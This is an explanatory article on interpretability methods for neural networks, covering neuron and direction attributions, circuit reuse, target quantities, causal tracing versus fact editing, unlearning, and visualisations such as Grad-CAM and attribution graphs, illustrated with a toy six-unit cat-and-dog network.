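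Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In a random sample of 500 neurons from the older GPT-2 XL, he estimated that about 70% had one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against reading these figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since the two aren't directly comparable.

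The estimates depend on how broadly a neuron's single job can be defined. "Pointed shapes" covers both cats and cars, and a broad enough description would cover almost anything. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the definition too loose and says several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that a neuron with a clear meaning could do something unexpected in combination with others. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and the technical paper had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the audit. Even if the 90% figure is correct, neurons would be easier to label, but researchers would still have to find out which ones affect a given output.

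### Directions that only seem to carry a feature

When the unit is a direction, a researcher can patch that direction and leave the rest of the layer alone. If v is a direction of length 1, h the layer's activations and h′ its activations on a second input, the patched activations are

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Researchers often use an optimiser to find the v whose patch has the desired effect on the output. This can go wrong, as in the example with six units. On the dog image, A and E are both 0 and the cat score is 7. On the cat image, A is 10 and E is still 0. If v is 0.997 parts A and 0.075 parts E, patching it from the cat image into the dog run adds about 9.94 to A and 0.75 to E. E has a weight of 4, so the score rises by 3 to 10, its value on the cat image.

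The network got its extra 3 points from C and D, which the patch didn't touch, even though the patch appears to show that v carries the difference between cats and dogs. The patch used A's information about which image was a cat to switch on E, which is inactive on both images. Patching A or E alone would do nothing, because A isn't an input to any later unit, and E has the same value on both images.

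Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this problem an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They report cases in indirect object identification and factual recall where a direction combines a part that later layers ignore with a normally dormant part that can affect the output. To check for this, they split the direction into these parts and patch each separately. They don't reject the method, and they describe a case where it finds a direction that the model does use.

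Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the check can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. If they are right, the network may still use a direction that fails the check. But as v shows, a successful patch doesn't prove that the network normally uses the patched direction.

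### Consistency and specificity

A unit can also be too coarse or too fine to support a given claim. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by building circuits from coarse units (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and from fine ones (single MLP neurons). They used five language models and six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions.

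Each of 1,000 examples of a task has a list of the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores for that example. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these lists. Reuse is the average share of an example's list that belongs to the circuit. If an example's list has 20 heads and blocks and 16 are in the circuit, its share is 80%. The table gives results for two attribution methods, RelP and EAP-IG (a form of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path).

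| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse with EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse with RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |

The coarse circuits were consistent from one example to the next, but they weren't specific to a task. Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy on a task fell when they ablated its own circuit, and compared that with the average drop when they ablated the other tasks' circuits. For coarse circuits, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. Most of these circuits contained the same MLP blocks, which seem to be necessary for almost everything. With neuron circuits, ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, but few neurons recurred across examples.

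The reuse figures for coarse and fine units are compatible, because an MLP block counts as reused even if different neurons inside it matter on each example. A task could also have some stable neurons despite the low reuse figure for neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 10% of the neurons is about 22,900, and 3.9% of those is about 900. Ablating the recurring neurons usually harmed the task much more than ablating random ones, so a small shared set could exist alongside many neurons that matter only for particular examples. This would be consistent with the 200 subject-verb agreement neurons that Arora and colleagues chose by average score.

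A picture of heads and blocks can therefore show where much of a model's computation happens, but labeling them "the addition circuit" would be misleading if ablating them harms performance on science questions as much as on addition. Learned features may not solve the problem, since Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that feature circuits don't recover both properties either.

The attribution method also affects which units are included in a circuit. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 for coarse units and 0.16 for neurons, where 1 would mean identical circuits. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

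### How large a group has to be

Groups of neurons are an intermediate choice. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied how large the groups must be for their scores to be reproducible. He ablated groups of MLP neurons on two separate halves of the data and measured the change in the model's loss on its written reasoning rather than on the final answer, which he found to be a poor target. He then compared the two rankings of the groups with a Spearman correlation.

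| Neurons in each group | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 for larger groups, but the ranking of single neurons was close to random because their effects were too small to measure. The median effect was 0.000024, while disturbances the size of a rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001.

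Adding up the scores of a group's neurons also failed to predict the effect of removing the group. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum of the individual effects was always negative, suggesting that the model would do better without the group, but removing the whole group made the model worse in 90% of cases. Mishra concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel instead of adding up. Measurement error could also explain this, since a sum of 100 values below the measurement floor could mostly reflect a small bias in the rounding.

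This result comes from one preprint on small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters), so the threshold of 100 neurons may not apply elsewhere. The preprint describes the effect of typical neurons on a long passage of reasoning, but a single neuron chosen for a narrow behaviour can have a large effect. For example, Llama-3.1-8B depends on one neuron in layer 23 to copy a name.

Groups chosen for what their members do together can also be much smaller. Shilov and colleagues found the six neurons for the word after "an" by scoring neurons on ten million prompts and linking those that repeatedly scored highly together. An algorithm then divided this network into communities, whose members have many links to one another and few to other neurons. A resolution setting controls how large the communities are, so Shilov and colleagues used several settings to find candidates. They also cite work by Feucht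 and others that traced addition in the same model to 28 neurons in one layer.

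## Choosing the target: important for which output and which purpose

A unit's score also depends on which output number the researcher wants to explain. Until now the six-unit network has had only a cat score. Suppose it has a dog score as well:

dog score = 3B + F

On the cat image, the dog score is 3·1 + 5 = 8, so cat wins 10 to 8. F adds 5 points to both scores. With zero as the reference, F's share is 5 if the question is why the cat score is 10, but 0 if the question is why the network chose cat rather than dog. B adds 2 points to the cat score and 3 to the dog score, so its share of the cat score is 2, but its share of cat's lead over dog is −1.

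### Five target quantities

The table shows how setting units to zero changes five common targets on the cat image. C and D are set to zero together because either can replace the other.

| Target quantity | Value before | Without F | Without B | Without C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat score | 10 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Cat score minus dog score | 2 | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| Probability of cat | 0.88 | 0 | +0.07 | −0.61 |
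| Loss, if the label is "cat" | 0.13 | 0 | −0.08 | +1.19 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.83 |

The simplest target is the raw class score. Dhamdhere and colleagues use it for image networks, taking the logit of the top label. This target ranks F first because it counts anything that raises the cat score, even if it raises the dog score by the same amount.

Taking the difference between two scores removes these shared contributions, but the researcher has to choose which alternative to compare against. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) uses such a target to explain why a missing word should be "is" instead of "are". The difference can miss a change in a third candidate's score. If ablating an attention head leaves the gap between "is" and "are" unchanged but raises "was" above both, the difference shows no effect, although the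 model now gives another answer.

The probability and the loss both take every candidate into account, but the loss also depends on the correct label. If the label on this photograph were "dog", the loss would start at 2.13 and removing C and D would lower it by 1.81, so the units behind the network's answer would look harmful. Loss is therefore a better target for studying a network's accuracy than for finding out why it gave a particular answer.

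KL divergence compares the whole output before and after the change, so it would register the rise of "was". But it is never negative, so although removing B makes the network more confident of the right answer, the divergence of 0.04 shows only that the output changed.

### Sports cars and convertibles

To compute internal influence, Leino and colleagues choose a quantity of interest, which is the target, and a distribution of interest, which determines which inputs count and how heavily. They showed the effect of changing the target on a photograph that the image network VGG16 labelled "sports car". When the target was the probability of that label, the two most influential units in one convolutional layer responded to the wheel and the side of the car. They then changed the target to the probability of "sports car" minus that of "convertible", and the most influential unit in the same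 layer responded to the region around the hard top, which a convertible lacks. Wheels are evidence for both labels, just as F is evidence for both cats and dogs.

### One input or many

Leino and colleagues also tested whether a ranking averaged over a class still works for single images. They switched off units in a late layer of VGG16, starting with the most influential. The predicted class's score fell almost as fast with the average ranking for the class as with a separate ranking for each image. The average ranking did much worse for pixels, which is unsurprising because a car can be anywhere in a photograph.

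In another test they kept only the units with the strongest average influence on a class, positive or negative, and removed the rest of the layer. This raised the share of chainsaw photographs the network recognised from 14% to 71%. Choosing the units by average activation raised it only to 21%. They tried different numbers of units and reported the best result, which inflates the scores of both reduced networks.

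Dhamdhere and colleagues found something similar when they looked for filters that matter to a whole class. They trained small classifiers to distinguish five labels using the activations of a few selected filters. With five filters, accuracy was 69% when they selected the filters by conductance and 47% when they selected them by activation.

Both results are for classes whose members are similar. Averaging over a more varied dataset can hide important units in two ways, as the example of three hypothetical units shows.

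| Effect on the target | Mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| +0.2 on every input | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| +4 on half of the inputs, −4 on the other half | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks the weak but steady unit first. Taking absolute values before averaging keeps the third unit's effects from cancelling, and Park and Jo (2026) do this in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* when they average attributions over facts. With absolute values, the rare unit in the first row still ranks last, even though it may determine the output whenever it acts. Squaring the effects before averaging raises it above the steady unit. A plot of the effects on individual inputs would show all three patterns.

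Even a single fact covers a distribution of inputs, because people can word it in many ways. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used causal tracing to look for the layer where a language model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. It found layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for a sentence beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower" and layer 20 for another wording. For the Space Needle, rewording moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but they make it risky to label a layer in a diagram as "the layer that stores the fact" based on one prompt.

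### The answer and the reasoning before it

A language model makes a separate prediction for every token, so a researcher who uses the loss also has to choose which tokens it covers. Mishra studied this choice in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. He scored each attention head by how much the loss rose when he replaced the head's output with its average, then pruned heads according to those scores and measured accuracy on grade-school maths problems.

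The loss on the final answer can be a poor target, because the model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning by then and only has to copy it. With the reasoning in context, this loss was only 0.00009 to 0.0036 in the four models, which left almost nothing to explain. Removing the reasoning raised it by 1.24 to 1.65. In the two models that had learned from a larger model's reasoning, a single head held at least 96% of the total importance, so pruning by these scores protected that head and chose among the others almost arbitrarily.

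The table compares this with scoring the tokens of the reasoning itself. Mishra pruned each model until its accuracy had roughly halved, and repeated the procedure using different sample problems to compute the scores.

| Model | Heads pruned | Accuracy lost by scoring the answer (points) | 95% interval | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
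| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

The accuracy gap is clear in the two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Mishra treats the results for the larger models as unresolved because they varied too much between repetitions. Accuracy also drops steeply around the pruning level he chose, so the gap might be smaller with lighter pruning.

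As a control, Mishra also scored heads by the loss on the answer with the reasoning removed, which is far from zero. Pruning by those scores lowered performance just as much, by 27.6 and 35.9 points in the smaller models, so the vanishing loss can't be the whole problem. The heads that matter for producing an answer directly may differ from those that matter for reasoning to it.

Mishra also tried a difference as the target, a neuron's importance for reasoning minus its importance for comparable text without reasoning. Ablating the top 1% of neurons by this "reasoning-specific" score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, whereas ablating the top 1% by plain importance raised it by 0.70. Part of the gap is expected, because the plain score estimates the same loss that the test measures. But the gap also reflects that subtracting leaves out many neurons the model needs for both reasoning and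 other text.

### Five purposes

Whether it is a mistake to leave such neurons out depends on what the ranking is for. When the six-unit network has both a cat score and a dog score, different units are useful for different purposes.

| Purpose | What the user needs | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Units whose removal never changes the choice between cat and dog | A, F and one of C and D |
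| Monitoring | A unit that reliably indicates a cat | A, C or D |
| Steering | The unit that raises cat's lead most for a small increase | E |
| Explaining | The units that put cat ahead of dog on this image | C and D |
| Editing | A weight that someone could change to make the network call this cat a dog | The weight on A |

A is the first unit to prune, even though it detects cats perfectly. It can be used to monitor what is in the photograph but not what the network decides, because if C and D failed, A would still indicate a cat while the network output "dog". E is the best unit for steering, but it is inactive on this image, so it does not belong in an explanation of the answer. An explanation for a person also has to use units that the person can understand, which may rule out some units with large effects.

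In the last row, nothing currently uses A, so its weight in the cat score is effectively 0. Changing that weight to −0.3 would lower the cat score by 3 on every cat image without changing it on other images. On this image the cat score would drop to 7, below the dog score of 8. A is therefore a good place to make the edit, even though no ablation or attribution would have suggested it.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

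The same thing seems to happen in language models. ROME, a method for editing facts, changes the weights of one MLP block so that a model completes a prompt with a new answer, for example placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. In GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on causal tracing results averaged over many facts. For individual facts, however, tracing often pointed to other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

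Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and took two measurements for each fact at each of several layers:

- The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that causal tracing, with noise on the subject, restores at that layer.
- The rewrite score is the success of a ROME edit at that layer, where p is the probability of the new, false answer:

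rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)

If the probability of "Sweden" rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the rewrite score would be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If facts are easiest to edit where tracing locates them, the rewrite score should rise with the tracing effect. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. The layer of the edit explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

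ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which could create a ceiling effect by leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it spared related facts. They also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is nearly what tracing itself does.

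Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, whereas an editor needs to know where a change would be most effective. They suggest that a model accumulates information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers have contributed. The new weight on A does this by outweighing C and D, which it leaves intact.

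They still credit tracing with helping to show that MLP blocks in the early and middle layers matter at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better at that token than at others. However, they tested two older models on short English prompts, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

The result also weakens a common argument, in which researchers edit a component they believe is responsible for a behaviour and take a successful edit as confirmation. If edits succeed in many places, success in one of them is weak evidence that the component there is responsible. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that the best available edits at random locations can work as well as retraining the whole model.

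### Replies and later evidence

Part of the disagreement is about results averaged over facts. Park and Jo compared these averages for tracing and editing, layer by layer, in two language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Averaged tracing can therefore identify the region to edit well in one model and poorly in another, which is compatible with tracing's failure to distinguish between individual facts.

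Another reply is that whole layers are too coarse. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons for each edit. Its method had the highest success rate and did the least damage to unrelated facts among the methods it compares that locate a fact before editing it, but fluency fell somewhat. It reports that methods guided by causal tracing often disturbed similar but unrelated facts. Finer localisation may therefore help keep an edit from affecting other facts, even if editing any of many layers would change the answer.

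The case for localisation is strongest when the goal is to erase information instead of overriding it. A model may stop stating a fact that is still stored in its weights, and someone could recover it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) therefore proposes editing the stage where the model looks the fact up, on the hypothesis that an attacker could otherwise extract it another way.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew beforehand where the information was stored. They trained the models on personal details of invented people divided into six groups, and let training on each group's details change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups using existing methods.

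The researchers scored how well each method found the right weights, with 1 for perfect targeting and 0.5 for changes that ignored the location. On email addresses in the smaller model, the most effective existing method suppressed the addresses well but scored 0.515, which means it hardly targeted the weights that held them. A simple method that was given the true location caused a similar amount of forgetting and did less harm to the model's general ability. When the researchers then trained the models on other personal details and questioned them repeatedly, the model changed by this simple method also leaked the fewest addresses.

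These results fit those of Hase and colleagues. An edit in the wrong place can change a model's output but may leave the old information recoverable. However, the best existing method resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driving licences. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that precise localisation may not always be possible. They forced the details into a small set of weights, whereas ordinary training may spread a fact much more widely.

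The kind of behaviour may also matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that localisation has far outperformed choosing components at random in studies of unlearning and editing. It attributes this to the tasks, which mostly concern facts held in MLP blocks, and argues that such circuits tend to stay in place during further training. For skills that depend on attention, localisation done before further training may no longer apply afterwards.

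### Whether one ranking could serve every purpose

Some evidence favours a common ranking. Park and Jo located facts by causal tracing, by gradient times activation and by setting MLP outputs to zero, and the layer rankings from the last two methods agreed closely with those from tracing (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). In Mishra's work, neurons with high plain importance also mattered more for reasoning than the supposedly specialised ones. A single list might therefore identify components that a model needs for many tasks, and it would save a great deal of computation.

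But all three of Park and Jo's methods measured the probability of the correct answer to factual prompts. Their agreement shows that the ranking holds when the operation changes. In Dream, the ranking did change when the purpose shifted from locating facts to editing them.

A ranking for one target also doesn't show which neurons matter for others. When Veloso and Schütze set the top 50 stereotype neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to zero, the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the right answer on factual gender also fell, from 91% to 80%. Reducing stereotyped answers without harming factual ones requires finding neurons that are important for the stereotypes but not for the facts, so importance has to be measured for both targets.

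Leino and colleagues take a similar view of the dispute over completeness. They reply to Dhamdhere and colleagues that a measure of sensitivity doesn't need to be complete, and they suspect that sensitivity and shares of credit suit different applications.

A shared ranking is easiest to defend as a shortlist of candidates for users to test for their own purpose. Park and Jo did this in effect. They used tracing to find where their models recall facts, but chose which layers to edit by trying every run of four consecutive layers and keeping the one where edits worked best.

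## Turning importance scores into a picture

To draw a set of scores, someone has to decide how each mark represents a unit, how to label it, whether to distinguish negative scores from positive ones, which units to combine, how many to show and what to report about the rest. These decisions can change which units a viewer thinks are important, even though the scores stay the same.

### Grouping and cutting

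With zero as the reference, F accounts for 5 points of the cat score, B for 2, and C and D for 1.5 each. A picture of the top two units would show F and B, which account for 7 of the 10 points. It would leave out C and D, which together account for 3 points, more than B. If the designer combines C and D before choosing the top two, the picture shows F and the pair, which account for 8 points, and leaves out B.

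| Rule for the cut | Single units | C and D combined |
|---|---|---|
| The two highest scores | F, B (7 points) | F, C+D (8 points) |
| Every score of 2 or more | F, B (7 points) | F, C+D, B (10 points) |
| The highest scores, until they cover 80% | F, B and either C or D (8.5 points) | F, C+D (8 points) |

Grouping can't rescue units whose scores are zero. Gradient times activation gives C and D nothing, so it gives the pair nothing too.

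The criterion for grouping units also matters. A, C and D all fire only on cat images, so a method that groups units by when they are active would put them together. A mark sized by the group's total activation on the cat image would show 12, of which 10 comes from A, which nothing uses. Grouping units by their effect on the score would leave A out.

A large group can rank highly because of a few of its members. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025), which searches for circuits at several levels of detail, reports finding many irrelevant neurons in components that coarser methods rate as important. Colouring a whole component as important would therefore overstate how much of it matters.

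The number of units a picture needs depends on how much of the output it is meant to explain. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched a language model for the part of each size that best approximates the full output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the most probable next tokens. A small picture might therefore explain those tokens but not the probabilities the model gives to the others.

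### Signs and the remainder

When some scores are negative, a picture can cover most of the total and still leave out large scores. With average activations as the reference, the shares are 1 for B, 1.2 each for C and D, −0.8 for E, and 0 for A and F, which add up to 2.6. A picture of C and D alone covers 2.4 of the 2.6, or 92%. The missing 0.2 is small because B's 1 and E's −0.8 mostly cancel. Adding B raises coverage to 131%. Reporting the omitted positive and negative shares separately is clearer.

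Adding up effects of opposite sign can also hide a connection. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes units in an image network that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. An earlier fine-texture unit excites such a detector in some positions and inhibits it in others. These effects cancelled when the researchers multiplied out the weights between the two units, so the diagram seemed to show no influence.

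Voss and colleagues usually draw only the largest weights. They say they don't know how much the many smaller ones matter.

### Marks and labels

The size of a mark can exaggerate a difference in scores. If a circle's diameter is proportional to the score, F's circle has 6.25 times the area of B's, although F's score is only 2.5 times as high. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead scales the area of each mark to the magnitude of the activations at the corresponding position in the photograph.

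The same interfaces label each channel with a feature visualisation instead of a word, on the argument that words lose detail. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in the length and droopiness of the ears they respond to. But Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualisations can also mislead.

Labels written by people can be wrong even when the examples look clear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied learned features that a language model uses for addition, and could check each one on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. From ordinary text examples, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for concepts with less definite boundaries, such as refusal.

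### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a heatmap that shows which regions of a photograph support a chosen class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually compute it from the last convolutional layer, which they expect to combine high-level concepts with some information about position. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a class score, before softmax, as the target quantity.
2. Run one backward pass to find the derivative of that score with respect to every activation in the layer.
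3. Average each channel's derivatives over all positions, which gives the channel a single weight.
4. Multiply each channel's grid of activations by its weight, and add the grids together.
5. Set negative values to zero and stretch the result over the photograph.

In symbols, if aₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at position p and there are Z positions,

αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂aₖ(p)

map(p) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · aₖ(p) )

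Suppose an ear channel has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4 in the top left of the photograph and 0 in the top right. A snout channel has a weight of −1 and an activation of 1 in the top left and 3 in the top right. The weighted sum is 0.5·4 − 1·1 = 1 in the top left and −3 in the top right. The last step turns −3 into 0, so only the top left is bright. A viewer can't tell that the snout channel reduced the brightness in the top left, or that the top right counted against the class instead of having no effect.

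Grad-CAM measures importance much as gradient times activation does, but it multiplies the activation at every position by the channel's average derivative. Suppose a channel has two positions and fires only at the first. If the derivative is 1 at the first position and −1 at the second, the average is 0 and the channel adds nothing to the map. A channel like F, with a positive weight and the same activation everywhere, would brighten the whole photograph evenly.

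Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and were worse at locating objects. To turn a map into a box around the object, they kept everything above 15% of the maximum and boxed the largest connected region. With the network VGG-16, the first guess had the wrong class or the wrong location on 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Neither method could have had an error rate below 30.4%, because VGG-16 misclassified that share of the images. The test measures how well a map locates the object, whether or not the network based its answer on the whole object.

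### From heatmaps to groups of neurons

A Grad-CAM map adds up all the channels at each position, so it can't show which channel made a region important. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* has an interface that instead gives each channel one score for the whole photograph. The scores show that a channel that detects floppy ears supported the label "Labrador retriever", but the user has to hover over the channel to see where it fired.

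Another of its interfaces combines positions and channels into groups. It arranges a layer's activations in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximates the table as a sum of a few patterns:

activation(p, k) ≈ Σ_g map_g(p) · mix_g(k)

Each group g has a map of where it is active and a mix of channels. The values in both are zero or positive, so the groups can only add to one another. Each image has its own set of groups.

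The table can contain activations, gradients or attributions, and the advice to prioritise one of them depending on the purpose is about which the groups should reproduce. The published example uses activations. In the six-unit network, groups that reproduced activations would give A a prominent place, but groups that reproduced attributions would leave it out, because its share is zero at every position.

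### The Activation Atlas

The designs above show one image at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a map of what one layer represents across a million images. They took the layer's activations at one random position in each image and used the UMAP algorithm to place similar lists of activations near each other on a plane. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and drew a feature visualisation of the average.

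In this atlas, a cell's size can show how many activations fell into it, whereas the size of a mark in the earlier interface shows how strong the activation is. Neither size measures the effect on the output.

Carter and colleagues label each cell with the class it supports most. To find that class, they use gradient times activation to estimate the effect of each list of activations on every class score, then average the estimates over the cell. The label doesn't always describe what the cell detects. One cluster of cells shows windows and strongly supports "fireboat", but it supports "streetcar" even more, so a label with only the top class would leave out "fireboat".

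In a view for a single class, a cell's opacity shows how much it contributes to the class. Cells with negative contributions are as transparent as cells with none. Carter and colleagues also made atlases that keep only some of the activations, and the rule for choosing them affects the picture. An atlas for "snorkel" that keeps only activations supporting "snorkel" more than any other class can leave out the fish that often appear with snorkellers. Keeping every activation with a large enough contribution to "snorkel" restores the fish.

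The grid is another form of grouping. Carter and colleagues warn that averaging over cells of the wrong size can hide important features, and some of their atlases use smaller cells as the user zooms in.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how parts of a language model affect one another on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues built these graphs by training a replacement for the model's MLP blocks, made of features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the replacement's errors. The strength of an edge between two features is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting them. The strengths of all the edges into a feature add up to the input to its nonlinear function.

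Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Find each node's influence on the output by multiplying the edges along every path and adding up the paths.
4. Keep the nodes with the most influence, up to 80% of the total.
5. Prune the remaining edges in a similar way, up to 98%.

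If A is the table of edges after the second step, the sum over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an output receives 6 from feature P and −2 from feature Q. After the first two steps, these edges are 0.75 and 0.25. If P gets half of its input from another feature, R, and Q gets all of its input from R, then R's influence is 0.75·0.5 + 0.25·1 = 0.625. R can stay in the graph without a direct edge to the output, and a feature that opposes the output can stay as easily as one that supports it.

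The table shows the effect of the threshold on one prompt, where the model has to complete an acronym. The score measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from nodes in the picture, counting pruned nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues call this score completeness, but it is different from the completeness that shares of credit can have.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|
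| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

No row is an obvious cutoff. Ameisen and colleagues say their thresholds are arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the graphs readable. Ablation gives some support to the ranking itself. On 20 prompts, a feature's influence predicted how ablating it would affect the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

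The error nodes are a good way to show what the features fail to capture, because they appear in the picture with their own edges. In one example, the model refused a request for malware disguised with odd capitals and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from, but a viewer could see that something was missing. *circuit-tracer*, a public software library for drawing these graphs, also includes error nodes.

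The graph also has gaps that no error node marks. The method takes the model's attention weights as given, so it can't explain them. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The graph also omits inactive features by default, so a unit like E would not appear, even if its inactivity explained the answer.

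The simplified diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* leave out more. The researchers combine features by hand into "supernodes", such as three features for the word "digital" that all help the model output a word starting with D. No automatic method they tried produced all the groups they needed. They also omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem, and deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagram accounts for. The score in the table therefore doesn't apply to these diagrams.

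### An explorer of neuron groups

Shilov and colleagues published an interactive explorer for the thousands of neuron groups they found in Llama-3.1-8B. To build the groups, they scored each neuron on each prompt by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the top prediction's log probability, then kept only the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. If twenty neurons in a layer contributed equally, fifteen would be missing from that prompt's list.

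Because the scores have no sign, the explorer includes groups that suppress a word as well as groups that promote one. For example, one group lowers the probability of "fraction", and another raises the probability of "each" in "each other". A viewer has to compare the predictions with and without a group to tell which kind it is.

The choice of score greatly affected which groups the method found. In a run on one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues used their tests of necessity and sufficiency to count how many other prompts had at least one layer whose contribution a group could explain.

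| Score used to choose the neurons | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation size | 2.72% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

The shuffled groups are groups found with activation times gradient whose neurons were randomly swapped within each layer. Choosing neurons by activation size did no better than these shuffled groups. In the main experiment, with ten million prompts, coverage reached 10.3%, so almost 90% of prompts had no layer that any group could explain. The explorer therefore shows some reusable parts of the model rather than the whole model.

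### Whether the pictures help people

An accurate picture can still fail to help the person looking at it. Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using the kinds of images researchers use to label channels. Experts and lay people saw images that strongly activate a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% with ordinary photographs. Guessing would give 50%.

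Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict which of two squares, each covering a different part of a photograph, would change a unit's activation more. Without any pictures of what the unit responds to, participants were right about 60% of the time. Feature visualisations raised this to about 68%, and ordinary photographs helped about as much.

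Both experiments were about a unit's activation, so someone could do well at them without knowing whether the unit affects the network's answer. Good example images would make A's behaviour easy to predict, for instance. The experiments support using photographs as labels, at least alongside constructed images.

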